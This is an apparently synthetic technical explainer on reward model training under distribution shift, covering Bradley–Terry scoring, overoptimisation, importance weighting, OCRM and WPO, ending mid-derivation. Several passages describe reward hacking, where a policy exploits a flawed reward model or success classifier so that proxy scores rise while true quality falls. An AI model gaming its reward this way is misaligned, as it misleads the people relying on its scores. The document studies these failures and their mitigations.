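# Importance weighting and domain adaptation in reward model training

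## Reward models, distribution shift and the corrections available

A reward model is a learned function that scores behaviour in place of a human judge. The behaviour may be a chatbot's answer, a camera image from a robot or a whole sequence of actions. Developers use reward models where people can recognise good behaviour more easily than they can define it. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides the method, abbreviated RLHF, into three steps: people judge examples, a reward model learns to imitate their judgements, and a policy (the model or agent under training) learns to produce behaviour that scores well. By 2023 RLHF was the main way to fine-tune the leading language models.

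A reward model is trained on examples that people have labelled, but the policy soon produces different ones that it also has to score. Fresh labels would help but take time and money, so researchers have looked for corrections that need few or none. Some reweight the old examples towards the new behaviour, some learn features that look the same in the old and new examples, and some broaden the training data in advance.

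### How human judgements become a score

For language models the usual label is a comparison. A labeller reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from a 1952 statistics paper on paired comparisons, links those choices to a score $R$ for each response:

$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \sigma\big(R(a) - R(b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

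Equal scores mean a 50% chance of winning, a one-point lead means 73%, and a three-point lead means 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise the average of $-\log \sigma(R_{\text{winner}} - R_{\text{loser}})$ over the labelled pairs. A pair's loss is about 0.05 when the winner is three points ahead and about 3.05 when it is three points behind, so confident mistakes dominate the average. The loss depends only on score differences, so adding ten points to the score of every response to a prompt changes nothing, and the absolute level of a score has no meaning.

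Robotics more often uses a success detector, a classifier that judges from an image whether the robot has completed its task. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, typically gathered 200 positive and 1,000 negative images per task by steering the robot by hand, which took about five minutes. The resulting classifiers were generally more than 95% accurate on evaluation data, and the policy received a reward of 1 for a detected success and 0 otherwise. *PAKT* (2026), a system for industrial assembly tasks, still uses this approach and gives a reward of 1 when the classifier's score exceeds 0.85. The accuracy measured on evaluation data may not hold during training, because the policy can reach states that no operator demonstrated. Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*,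 warned that an agent can learn to exploit such a classifier just as it exploits a badly written reward.

### Overoptimisation

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a toy example in which a language model answers a prompt in one of three ways, with probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. The true acceptability of the answers is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward model mixes acceptability with a spurious feature that is strong in the rare answer, and it scores the answers 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. It appears to work well on ordinary samples because it ranks the two common answers correctly and the third almost never appears.

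Suppose the developer uses best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Expected acceptability is 0.74 with one draw and 0.84 with four. With a hundred draws, the rare answer appears 87% of the time and is chosen whenever it appears, so expected acceptability falls to 0.47. Across the same three cases, the expected score rises from 0.55 to 0.61 to 0.64. This is overoptimisation, where the learned reward keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. Reinforcement learning, which changes the policy itself instead of filtering its output, produces the same pattern.

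Measuring the effect with people is expensive because they must judge the policy's output again at every stage. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this with a design that many later experiments copy. A large "gold" reward model replaces the human judges. It labels pairs of responses, a smaller proxy reward model trains on those labels, and a policy trains against the proxy. The gold model can then score the policy's output as often as needed. Their gold model had 6 billion parameters, their proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion, and their dataset had 100,000 comparisons, a tenth of which were held out.

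"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" plots the gold score, given by a reward model standing in for human judgement, against the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from its starting point. Under best-of-n sampling, the gold score followed $d(\alpha - \beta d)$, where $d$ is the square root of the divergence, and so peaked at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$. Proxy reward models trained on more comparisons did better, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 barely beat chance. The standard precaution is to penalise the divergence, which keeps the policy near the labelled data. In these experiments the penalty acted like stopping early and did not improve the gold score at any given distance.

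*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that the gold model is much bigger because human preferences are too complex for a network of finite capacity to capture, and the size gap imitates that. An obvious weakness of this design is that the gold model is also a reward model with its own blind spots, so a policy that scores well on it might not satisfy people.

The pattern also appears in newer settings. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), where the reward came from written grading criteria, the gold score on medical questions peaked at 31.2% near training step 240 and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to score apologies highly. But a changing policy does not always make the reward less accurate. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) checked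 a reward built from a language-model judge against an answer key on all 25,600 samples of a run. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy for all 100 steps. The run was short and used questions with definite answers, so the result may not carry over to open-ended writing, but it does show that reward degradation should be measured in each case.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

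The source is the distribution the labeled data came from, and the target is the distribution on which the reward model has to work. The input $x$ is an image, or a prompt with two responses, and $y$ is the correct label. The joint distribution factors as $p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$ or as $p(y)\,p(x \mid y)$, and the standard kinds of shift differ in which factor changes between source and target.

Under covariate shift, $p(x)$ changes but $p(y \mid x)$ stays the same. For example, a summarisation policy drifts towards longer summaries, but a labeller shown any particular pair would choose as before. Under label shift, $p(y)$ changes but $p(x \mid y)$ stays the same. For example, a success detector trained on one success for every five failures is applied to a robot that succeeds nearly every time, but successes and failures each look as they did in training. Under concept shift, $p(y \mid x)$ changes.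 For example, a company tells its labellers to start preferring brief answers, and the same pair now gets the opposite label.

Concept shift is the hardest of these, as *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) points out, because no method can be robust to arbitrary changes in how labels depend on inputs. Old labels are wrong for the new concept, and unlabelled data cannot reveal this. Policy training in RLHF looks mostly like covariate shift, since the same judge evaluates new responses. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) analyses overoptimisation as covariate shift.

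### The weighting identity

Covariate shift has a textbook correction. The developer wants the average loss on the target but has labels only from the source. Multiplying and dividing by the source probability gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}[\ell] = \sum_{x,y} p_T(x)\,p(y \mid x)\,\ell(x,y) = \sum_{x,y} p_S(x)\,\frac{p_T(x)}{p_S(x)}\,p(y \mid x)\,\ell(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}[w\,\ell]$$

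where $w(x) = p_T(x)/p_S(x)$ is the importance weight, or density ratio. An example three times as common in the target as in the source counts three times. The source must cover the target, meaning that every input with positive probability in the target has positive probability in the source.

Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, showed that whether to use importance weights depends on the model being fitted. If the model class is misspecified, meaning it cannot represent the true relation between inputs and labels, density-ratio weights are asymptotically optimal, and the unweighted fit converges to the wrong answer however much data there is. If the class can represent the true relation, the unweighted fit is optimal and weights only add variance, because a correct model is correct at every input and the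 same parameters are best whichever inputs are most common. Weighting matters for a misspecified model because the model cannot be right at every input, and the weights affect where its errors fall.

Take a reward model that can only fit a straight line in response length. Let true quality be 3, 4 and 3 for responses of 100, 200 and 300 words. The labelled data contain mostly short responses and the policy now writes mostly long ones. Fitting by least squares gives this:

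| Length (words) | True quality | Source share | Target share | Weight | Unweighted line | Weighted line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 3.18 | 3.91 |
| 200 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 3.55 | 3.55 |
| 300 | 3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 | 3.91 | 3.18 |

The unweighted line slopes upwards, so it rewards length without limit. It correctly ranks 83% of the source pairs that differ in true quality but only 17% of the target pairs, and collecting a million more source labels would not change the second figure. The weighted line correctly ranks 83% of the target pairs. It is still a straight line, however, and a policy that followed it far enough would end up writing 100-word responses, where the line is wrong again. Anyone who uses weights while the policy is changing therefore has to keep recomputing them.

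Suppose instead that true quality is a linear function of length, observed with some noise. Both the weighted and unweighted fits then converge on the truth. For large samples, the expected squared error on the target is 3.45σ²/n without weights and 5.2σ²/n with them, where σ² is the noise variance and n is the number of labels. Weighting therefore raises the error by about half and has no offsetting benefit.

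Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, proved a much stronger version of this. When the model is well specified, no method beats the ordinary unweighted fit by more than a constant factor in the worst case. They also argue that modern networks are so expressive that they are "approximately" well specified. Ackermann and colleagues assume the reverse, that the human reward generally lies outside what the reward model can represent. Theory has not settled this disagreement. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) noted a lack of systematic work on misspecified models with more parameters than data. It also describes an earlier observation that weights affected a neural network early in training, but that the effect faded once the network had separated the classes.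 The gold-reward-model design tends to favour weighting, because a proxy much smaller than its gold model is deliberately misspecified, and weighting should do best in that case.

### What the weights cost

The price of weighting has a handy summary, the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{(\sum_i w_i)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The effective sample size formula estimates how many equally weighted examples would give the same precision. It returns the full count when all weights are equal and roughly 1 when one weight is enormous. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2022), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, trace its derivation to a 1992 technical report by Augustine Kong and treat it as a rule of thumb. In the length example, it reduces 1,000 labels to 342. The exact large-sample answer for that fit is 385 when the true relationship is a straight line, so the formula is reasonably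 close in that case.

Weights on text tend to be far more uneven than that. The probability of a response is a product over its tokens (the word fragments a language model emits one at a time), so the logarithm of its weight is a sum of many small terms, and a normal distribution is a natural first approximation. If the log-weights are normal with standard deviation $s$, the effective sample size is a fraction $\mathbb{E}[w]^2/\mathbb{E}[w^2] = e^{s^2}/e^{2s^2} = e^{-s^2}$ of the actual one. Ackermann and colleagues trained on 278,496 pairs, which would count as about 102,000 at $s = 1$, about 5,100 at $s = 2$, and about 34 at $s = 3$. If each token adds an independent log-ratio with a standard deviation of 0.2, a pair reaches $s = 2$ at 100 tokens and $s = 3$ at 225.

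For best-of-n sampling, the effective sample size can be calculated exactly, without assuming a normal distribution. As a fraction of the original sample, it is $(2n-1)/n^2$ for single responses and the square of that for pairs. Reweighting those 278,496 pairs towards a best-of-10 policy leaves an effective sample of about 10,000, compared with 110 for best-of-100 and one for best-of-1,000. Coverage holds in theory because a language model gives every possible response some probability, but in practice the effective sample becomes too small to be useful. It shrinks most under heavy optimisation, where the correction would be most useful. Practitioners therefore usually flatten the weights by raising them to a power below one, accepting some bias in return for a larger effective sample.

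The number of comparisons also limits what any weighting scheme can achieve. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used the gold-model design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The gain in gold score grew roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the permitted KL divergence. Once $K$ exceeds about $\log M$, letting the policy move further from its starting point brings no further gain, and adding comparisons raises the limit only slowly. The paper also proves an upper bound that holds however the developer uses the comparisons, so it covers reweighting too. The proof relies on a stylised model in which the quality of one response carries no information about another, whereas real reward models do generalise between responses.

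### Invariant features and wider data

The second family of corrections changes the reward model's features instead of reweighting its training examples. In unsupervised domain adaptation, the developer has labelled source data and unlabelled target data, and trains the network so that its internal features have the same distribution in both. If images from an old camera and a new one produce indistinguishable features, a success detector fitted on the old camera's labels may work on the new one. Domain-adversarial training does this by training a second network to identify the domain from the features, while training the features to make that network fail. The approach needs no density ratio and can work even where source and target images never overlap. However, matching the overall distributions does not guarantee that target successes are matched with source successes. If the robot succeeds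 20% of the time in the source and 90% in the target, forcing the feature distributions to match will give some target successes the features of source failures.

Another approach is to broaden the training data so that the source distribution covers the target. Augmentation takes a labelled example, changes something that should not affect the verdict, such as a response's formatting or an image's lighting, and keeps the label. Domain randomisation varies such conditions at random throughout the training data, usually in a simulator, so that the real setting looks like one more variation. Neither technique needs target data, but someone must know in advance which changes are irrelevant, and a wrong guess teaches the reward model to ignore something people care about. For example, if answers padded with repetition keep their original labels, the model learns to ignore padding, even though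 a labeller who values brevity would rate the padded answers lower.

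## Reweighting preference pairs towards the current policy

Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling (OCRM), which Ackermann and colleagues proposed in 2025, is the most direct test of importance weighting on a language-model reward. OCRM periodically pauses policy training and retrains the reward model on the original comparisons, giving more weight to pairs that the current policy is more likely to generate. It needs no new responses or labels, and it beat ordinary reinforcement learning in all six settings tested. However, it is unclear whether the weights caused the improvement, because OCRM also changes how the policy trains, and the weights in the language experiments were almost equal.

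### Why more labels do not close the gap

The starting policy $\pi_1$ is trained to imitate example responses, and it generated all the labelled pairs. Reinforcement learning then turns it into a series of later policies $\pi_i$. Let $L_i(\theta)$ be the average Bradley–Terry loss of a reward model with parameters $\theta$ on pairs from $\pi_i$.

With unlimited labels, ordinary training finds the parameters $\theta^\circ$ that minimise $L_1$. A developer who wants accurate scores for $\pi_i$ needs the parameters $\theta^*$ that minimise $L_i$. By definition

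$$L_i(\theta^\circ) \ge L_i(\theta^*)$$

and more pairs from $\pi_1$ cannot shrink the difference, since $\theta^\circ$ is already the result of infinitely many. Statisticians call such an estimate inconsistent. The error carries over to the policy: each update follows a gradient computed from the reward model's scores, so the wrong parameters generally give the wrong gradient too.

Ackermann and colleagues write that the two sides are typically equal only at the first training step. This claim applies Shimodaira's result on misspecified models to RLHF, so it depends on their assumption that the reward model cannot represent the human reward exactly. It is still unknown how badly misspecified a large network is, and the size of the gap has to be measured in experiments.

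### The weight of a pair

OCRM's weight is the probability of a labelled pair under the current policy divided by its probability under the starting one. For a prompt $s$ with winning response $a_w$ and losing response $a_l$,

$$w = \frac{P(s)\,\pi_i(a_w \mid s)\,\pi_i(a_l \mid s)\,P(a_w \succ a_l \mid s)}{P(s)\,\pi_1(a_w \mid s)\,\pi_1(a_l \mid s)\,P(a_w \succ a_l \mid s)} = \frac{\pi_i(a_w \mid s)}{\pi_1(a_w \mid s)} \cdot \frac{\pi_i(a_l \mid s)}{\pi_1(a_l \mid s)}$$

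The prompt's probability cancels because both policies answer the same prompts, and the probability of the labeller's choice cancels under covariate shift. The pair's weight is therefore the product of two probability ratios, one for each response. If the winner has become four times as likely and the loser half as likely, the pair gets a weight of 2.

A developer can calculate both ratios exactly by running the two models over the stored text, with no density estimation. This requires knowing $\pi_1$, the denominator, for every response, so it doesn't work for pairs written by people or by a chatbot that does not reveal its probabilities.

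Ackermann and colleagues prove a bound for the weighted fit. Let $\tilde\theta$ be the parameters that minimise the weighted loss on $N$ labelled pairs. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$L_i(\tilde\theta) - L_i(\theta^*) \le 4W\,\mathfrak{R}_N(\mathcal{F}) + W C \sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}}$$

Here $W$ is the largest weight, $C$ is the largest loss on a pair, and $\mathfrak{R}_N(\mathcal{F})$ is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well this class of reward models can fit random noise. Both terms vanish as $N$ grows, so under shift the weighted fit converges to the right answer, unlike the ordinary fit. Setting $W = 1$ gives the bound for ordinary training without shift, so weighting multiplies that bound by $W$. Since both terms usually shrink like $1/\sqrt{N}$, offsetting a tenfold increase in $W$ takes a hundred times as many labels.

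With the paper's values of 278,496 pairs and $\delta = 0.05$, the second term equals $0.0051\,WC$. The excess loss can never exceed $C$, so the bound is uninformative once $W$ passes about 194. A pair of 50-token summaries reaches that weight when its tokens become, on average, 5.4% more likely. Any policy that has learned much will go well beyond this. The theorem is correct about the limit of infinite data, but it gives no assurance at the dataset sizes in use.

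### Flattened and relative weights

Two standard remedies make the weights less extreme. Flattened weights raise the ratio to a power $\eta$ between 0 and 1. A power of 1 gives the exact weight and a power of 0 makes every weight equal to one. Relative weights, which Makoto Yamada and colleagues introduced in 2011, replace the source distribution in the denominator with a mixture of source and target. If $r$ is the exact ratio, the relative weight is

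$$r_\alpha = \frac{r}{\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,r}$$

which can never exceed $1/(1-\alpha)$. With $\alpha = 0.9$ the cap is 10.

OCRM's language experiments use both at once, with $\alpha = 0.9$ and $\eta = 0.001$. An exponent this small accounts for nearly all of their combined effect. The largest weight any pair can receive is $10^{0.001}$, or about 1.0023. If the two responses in a pair have together become $e^{80}$ times less likely (a log-ratio of −80), the exact weight is practically zero, but the flattened weight is $e^{-0.08}$, about 0.92. Log-ratios of this order are plausible, since the paper plots policies whose KL divergence from the starting policy reaches tens of units per response.

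So the reward model still learns from every pair, but the pairs that the policy no longer generates get about nine-tenths of the weight of the rest. This removes the variance problem. If the log-ratios had a standard deviation of 40, the effective sample size would be 99.8% of the full set. But it also removes nearly all of the correction, and the consistency theorem no longer applies, because the fit with flattened weights converges to the minimiser of a different loss.

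The paper justifies the exponent $\eta = 0.001$ by stating that, for the 106-token responses in its chatbot experiments, it "approximately uses the geometric mean of the token-wise density ratios." But this exponent is five to nine times smaller than a geometric mean requires. A geometric mean over the 212 tokens of a pair has an exponent of 1/212, or 0.0047. Averaging within each response and multiplying the two results, which follows the form of the weight more closely, gives 1/106, or 0.0094. An exponent of 0.001 would suit a pair with about 1,000 tokens. For the pair with a log-ratio of −80, the two versions of the geometric mean give weights of 0.69 and 0.47, while $\eta = 0.001$ gives 0.92. The mismatch is larger for responses shorter than 106 tokens.

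### The training loop

The theory calls for a new reward model after every policy update, which would cost far too much. OCRM retrains once per round instead:

1. Fit the reward model to the labelled pairs, weighted for the current policy. In the first round all weights are one.
2. Train the policy against it for 100,000 generated responses. The KL penalty now measures distance from the policy at the start of the round, where in ordinary RLHF it measures distance from $\pi_1$.
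3. Reset the value function and the optimiser's running averages, then return to step 1.

The value function is part of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the reinforcement-learning algorithm used in most of these experiments. It is a second network that predicts the score a response to a given prompt will receive, so that PPO can reinforce responses that score higher than predicted. The value function is reset because a new reward model makes its old predictions useless. The penalty moves because a correctly reweighted reward model should be accurate near the current policy.

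Ackermann and colleagues tried rounds of 10,000, 25,000, 50,000 and 100,000 responses, and the longest gave the best gold score, both at the end and at any given divergence from the starting policy. They suggest that shorter rounds did worse because the value function's error stays high for roughly the first 20,000 responses after each reset. That may well be right, but the result still fits poorly with the covariate-shift account, under which frequent correction should help.

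### Results on summaries and short chats

The experiments follow the gold-model design of Gao and colleagues. The gold model is Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, an 8-billion-parameter model that led a public benchmark among reward models under 10 billion parameters at the time. It always labels the response it scores higher as preferred, so the labels lack the random disagreement that human labellers would add. The policies come from the open Pythia and Qwen 2.5 model families and have 1 to 6.9 billion parameters. In most runs the proxy reward model is the same size as the policy. The main task is TL;DR, which involves summarising Reddit posts. The other task uses a version of the AlpacaFarm chatbot dataset, limited to prompts of at most 512 tokens and answers of at most 106.

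Direct preference optimisation (DPO), one of the comparison methods, trains the policy on the labelled pairs without a separate reward model, raising the probability of winners relative to losers. The table gives the share of test prompts on which the gold model rated the policy's response above the dataset's reference response.

| Task and model | Start | DPO | PPO | OCRM, two rounds | OCRM, three rounds |
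|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 43.7% | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| TL;DR, Qwen 1.5B | 31.6% | 76.1% | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| TL;DR, Pythia 2.8B | 28.1% | 64.8% | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| TL;DR, Pythia 6.9B | 27.5% | 70.3% | 64.9%* | 78.6%* | 79.8%* |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 12.5% | 12.4% | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 1.5B | 39.3% | 67.6% | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

*These runs used GRPO instead of PPO. GRPO is a variant of PPO that scores each response against the average for several responses to the same prompt, so it needs no value function.

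Only the first row averages over multiple seeds. It uses three, each with its own starting policy and labelled pairs, and the standard deviations are 2.7 points for PPO, 2.9 for two rounds and 1.7 for three. The gains of 8.5 to 10.7 points are much larger than those deviations. In the chat rows, the gains over PPO are only 2.4 to 4.0 points on one seed each, and a third round made Pythia 1B slightly worse.

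DPO beats plain reinforcement learning in three of the six rows, and on Pythia 2.8B it also beats two rounds of OCRM. PPO's 47.3% in that row looks oddly low. It reached 62.9% with a model about a third of the size, and the KL penalty was not tuned on the larger model for lack of resources. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same first author, reports 68.5% for GRPO with a tuned penalty on the same model and task. Against that figure, OCRM's lead would be about 7 points instead of 28. DPO also did better than the reinforcement-learning methods when there were few labelled pairs, although OCRM stayed ahead of PPO as the dataset shrank.

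On one seed with Pythia 1B, further rounds raised the win rate from 71.7% after three rounds to 74.4% after four and 74.9% after five. Answers became slightly less varied than under PPO. Among 20 answers to each chat prompt, the average number with distinct meanings was 11.3 after three rounds, compared with 11.9 under PPO.

These results could reflect the preferences of one gold model, Skywork, so Ackermann and colleagues repeated the summarisation experiment using GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to both label the pairs and judge the result. The starting policy won 30.1% of comparisons, PPO 57.0%, and OCRM 62.9% after two rounds and 70.4% after three. Because GPT-4.1 nano tended to favour whichever summary came first, the evaluation showed it each pair in both orders and counted contradictory verdicts as ties. The experiment shows that the gain does not depend on Skywork, but not that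 people would agree with the verdicts, because the same model again labelled the training pairs and judged the results.

OCRM takes modestly longer than PPO. On eight A100 GPUs, PPO took 549 minutes, including training the first reward model, and three rounds of OCRM took 653. Each retraining added 52 minutes, about ten of which went to calculating the weights. Generating text took most of the time in both cases.

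### What the weights contributed

OCRM differs from PPO in the reward model, the KL reference and the resets, so comparing full OCRM with PPO cannot show which of these changes caused a difference in performance. The paper's ablation, run on one seed with Pythia 1B, separates the effects of some of them.

| Variant | Win rate | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% | −8.62 |
| PPO with value function and optimiser reset | 60.0% | −8.41 |
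| PPO with moving KL reference | 67.5% | −7.71 |
| OCRM, two rounds | 68.6% | −7.56 |
| OCRM, three rounds | 71.7% | −7.28 |
| Retraining with all weights equal to one | not run | not run |

Moving the KL reference while keeping the original reward model gains 7.9 points. The full method adds another 1.1 points in two rounds or 4.2 in three. The paper does not specify how long the variant with the moving reference trained, so it is unclear which of these is the fair comparison. The standard deviation between seeds on the same task was 2 to 3 points, so the 1.1-point difference could easily be noise.

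Even the remainder cannot be attributed to the weights alone, because OCRM also fits a new reward model each round. The run in the last row of the table would isolate the effect of the weights by retraining on the same pairs with equal weights, while moving the reference and resetting the value function as before. Ackermann and colleagues did not include this run, which would take about eleven hours on the same machine.

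There is a specific reason to expect that control to do well. If a round of training runs to its optimum under penalty strength $\beta$, the policy it produces is proportional to $\pi_i \exp(R_i/\beta)$, where $R_i$ is that round's reward model. Chaining $m$ rounds gives

$$\pi_{m+1} \propto \pi_1 \exp\!\left(\frac{R_1 + R_2 + \dots + R_m}{\beta}\right)$$

In the ideal case, the final policy optimises the average of all $m$ reward models under a penalty of $\beta/m$. Averaging reward models is a known way to reduce overoptimisation, because their individual errors partly cancel. Even models fitted to the same pairs in different random orders differ somewhat, so some of OCRM's gain could come from averaging rather than from the importance weights.

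The runs testing different exponents all used two rounds on Pythia 1B, again with a single seed. The third column is the weight each setting assigns to a pair with a log-ratio of −80.

| $\eta$ | $\alpha$ | Weight at −80 | Win rate | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.92 | 74.4% | −6.83 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.92 | 74.3% | −6.88 |
| 0.003 | 1 | 0.79 | 70.0% | −7.36 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.45 | 74.3% | −6.87 |
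| 0.03 | 1 | 0.09 | 72.2% | −7.12 |
| PPO | – | – | 64.4% | −7.92 |

If the weights drove the improvement, stronger weighting should change the win rate in some regular way. Down the table, the influence of an abandoned pair drops tenfold, but the win rate varies between 70.0% and 74.4% with no trend. Two runs of the default setting (two rounds, $\eta = 0.001$, $\alpha = 0.9$) differed by more than that, scoring 74.4% here and 68.6% in the ablation. As Ackermann and colleagues note, every value in the table improves on PPO. But the table doesn't include $\eta = 0$, where all the weights are one, and since the results for 0.001 and 0.01 are so close, that setting would probably give a similar win rate.

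The 2026 follow-up strengthens the suspicion. Ackermann and colleagues treat the moving KL reference as a separate method, which they call reference resets, and note that the OCRM ablation had included it. They used the same task, gold model and number of labelled pairs as the OCRM experiments, and never retrained the reward model. Reference resets raised Pythia 1B from 62.2% under GRPO to 78.1%, higher than OCRM reached with that model even after five rounds. The gains were 7.9 points on Pythia 2.8B and 16.1 on Qwen 0.5B. The comparison with OCRM is not controlled, because the later work used GRPO throughout, tuned the penalty separately for each method and trained on a different schedule.

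Moving the reference helps a lot even though the reward model stays the same, and a weaker penalty does not fully explain the gain. The formula above implies that moving the reference weakens the penalty when all the $R_i$ are equal, but in the follow-up's experiments a lower $\beta$ could not match the moving reference. Lowering $\beta$ step by step during training came closer but also fell short. The follow-up attributes the gain to continued training after the reward has levelled off, which lets the policy settle into a flatter region where small changes to its parameters hardly alter the reward. In one run, the reward model's loss on the policy's current responses, measured with gold labels, fell late in each round as the policy settled. So an unchanged reward model can become more accurate for the policy because the policy has moved towards responses that the model scores correctly.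 This would also explain why long rounds suit OCRM.

On Qwen 1.5B, however, reference resets did not help (82.5% without them and 82.0% with them), whereas OCRM had raised the same model from 80.5% to 89.6%. These are single runs with different algorithms, so they are weak evidence, but they are the best hint in the language experiments that retraining the reward model has an effect of its own. They still do not separate the effect of the importance weights from that of retraining.

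Stronger evidence for the weights comes from a much smaller experiment. Ackermann and colleagues set up a problem with one state, in which an action is a point in a square and the true reward is a surface with many ripples. The reward model has a single hidden layer of four units and cannot represent this surface. The policy starts as a broad normal distribution in the middle of the square. Under plain PPO, the true reward rises and then declines, while the reward model's accuracy on the policy's own pairs falls. When the reward model is retrained every 200,000 samples with exact, unflattened weights, its accuracy recovers each time and the policy gets close to the optimum in three rounds.

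Shimodaira's theory predicts a benefit in this small experiment because the model is far too simple to fit the truth and, in two dimensions, the early policy leaves plenty of samples near the later one. Neither condition holds as clearly for language, where the proxies have a billion parameters or more and exact weights would leave almost no effective data. The small experiment also measured the reward model's accuracy under the new policy, which the weights are supposed to improve. For the language models, the paper reports how the policies scored but not how accurately the retrained reward models ranked the new policy's responses. Its claim that reweighting yields a more accurate reward model therefore has direct support only from the two-dimensional experiment.

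### Weighting preferences without a reward model

DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs, which look less and less like the policy's own output as the policy changes. Weighted Preference Optimization (*WPO*; Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) multiplies the DPO loss on each pair by $\pi_\theta(a_w \mid s)\,\pi_\theta(a_l \mid s)$, the probability that the current policy would write both responses.

The WPO weights are derived from a thought experiment in which the current policy writes two responses to a sampled prompt, and the pair is kept only if it already has a label in the dataset. Repeated indefinitely, this yields each labelled pair in proportion to its probability under the current policy, so DPO on the resulting sample is equivalent to weighted DPO on the original one. Ackermann and colleagues object that the original pairs did not enter the dataset with equal probability. Suppose that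 one response has probability 0.5 and another 0.1, both when the data were collected and now. The correct weights are equal because the probabilities have not changed, but WPO weights the more common response five times as heavily, even though it already appears five times as often. The WPO weight is a correct importance weight only if the data came from a uniform distribution over responses. However, unlike OCRM, WPO can use pairs from models whose probabilities are unavailable.

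Raw probabilities of whole responses are tiny and vary enormously, so WPO takes the geometric mean over tokens. It then makes a second adjustment, because a policy is more confident on some prompts than on others, and its own responses would otherwise get unequal weights. The default version divides each token's probability by the value expected for a token sampled from the policy at that position:

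$$w(s,a) = \exp\!\left(\frac{1}{|a|}\sum_{t=1}^{|a|} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s, a_{<t})}{\sum_v \pi_\theta(v \mid s, a_{<t})^2}\right)$$

Here $|a|$ is the number of tokens in the response and $v$ runs over the vocabulary. This brings the weights of the policy's own responses closer together and gives less typical responses less weight.

The test of WPO isolates the effect of weighting better than the test of OCRM does, because plain DPO is WPO with all weights equal to one. Zhou and colleagues ran both methods with five seeds on about 63,000 pairs written by other models. They scored the results with AlpacaEval 2, an automated benchmark that compares answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo and corrects for length. WPO raised the win rate of Mistral 7B from 20.6% to 24.4% and that of Llama 3 8B from 28.2% to 33.8%, with standard deviations of 0.5 to 1.4 points. On MT-bench, which grades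 answers out of ten, the scores differed by 0.04 or less. Zhou and colleagues also used data that mixed in responses from the policy's own starting model, which leaves less shift to correct. Llama's gain on AlpacaEval 2 shrank to 1.6 points, as expected, but Mistral's was 4.1, about the same as before.

WPO's advantage over DPO was less reliable in the OCRM experiments, where the starting policy had generated every pair. WPO beat DPO in three of the six settings, by at most 3.3 points, and lost in the other three, by up to 3.1. Ackermann and colleagues still describe this as a consistent improvement. They used the length-normalised weights without the second adjustment because the public code contained only that version.

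Phuc, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, return to a proper ratio. They multiply the loss of DPO and similar algorithms by an importance ratio that takes the reference policy into account, and clip the ratio at a maximum to control variance. Clipping limits the largest weight, the $W$ in OCRM's bound, to a number the developer chooses. Unlike flattening, it leaves small weights unchanged, so a pair with a log-ratio of −80 still has almost no effect on the loss. They report less overoptimisation than with other remedies, with the greatest benefit when regularisation is weak. That fits the covariate-shift account, because a loosely constrained policy drifts furthest from its data.

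## Estimating weights from samples of labelled and visited states

OCRM can calculate its weights exactly because a language model assigns a probability to any stored text. But suppose an operator steers a robot arm by hand and labels the camera images as successes or failures, and a policy then moves the arm into other positions. The developer can't calculate the probability of a particular image under the operator or the policy, and must instead estimate the importance weights from the operator's labelled images and the policy's unlabelled ones.

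How well this works depends mostly on how much the labelled and visited states overlap. In the best controlled test, on simulated advertising, estimated weights made a reward model much more accurate when overlap was limited and slightly less accurate when it was high. When a classifier can separate the two sets almost perfectly, the weights are close to useless, whatever method the developer uses to estimate them.

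### Turning a classifier into a weight

Let $p_L$ be the density of the labelled states and $p_V$ the density of the states the policy visits. The developer pools $n_L$ labelled and $n_V$ visited states and trains a classifier to predict which set a state came from. The success labels play no part in this. By Bayes' rule, the ideal classifier gives "visited" the probability

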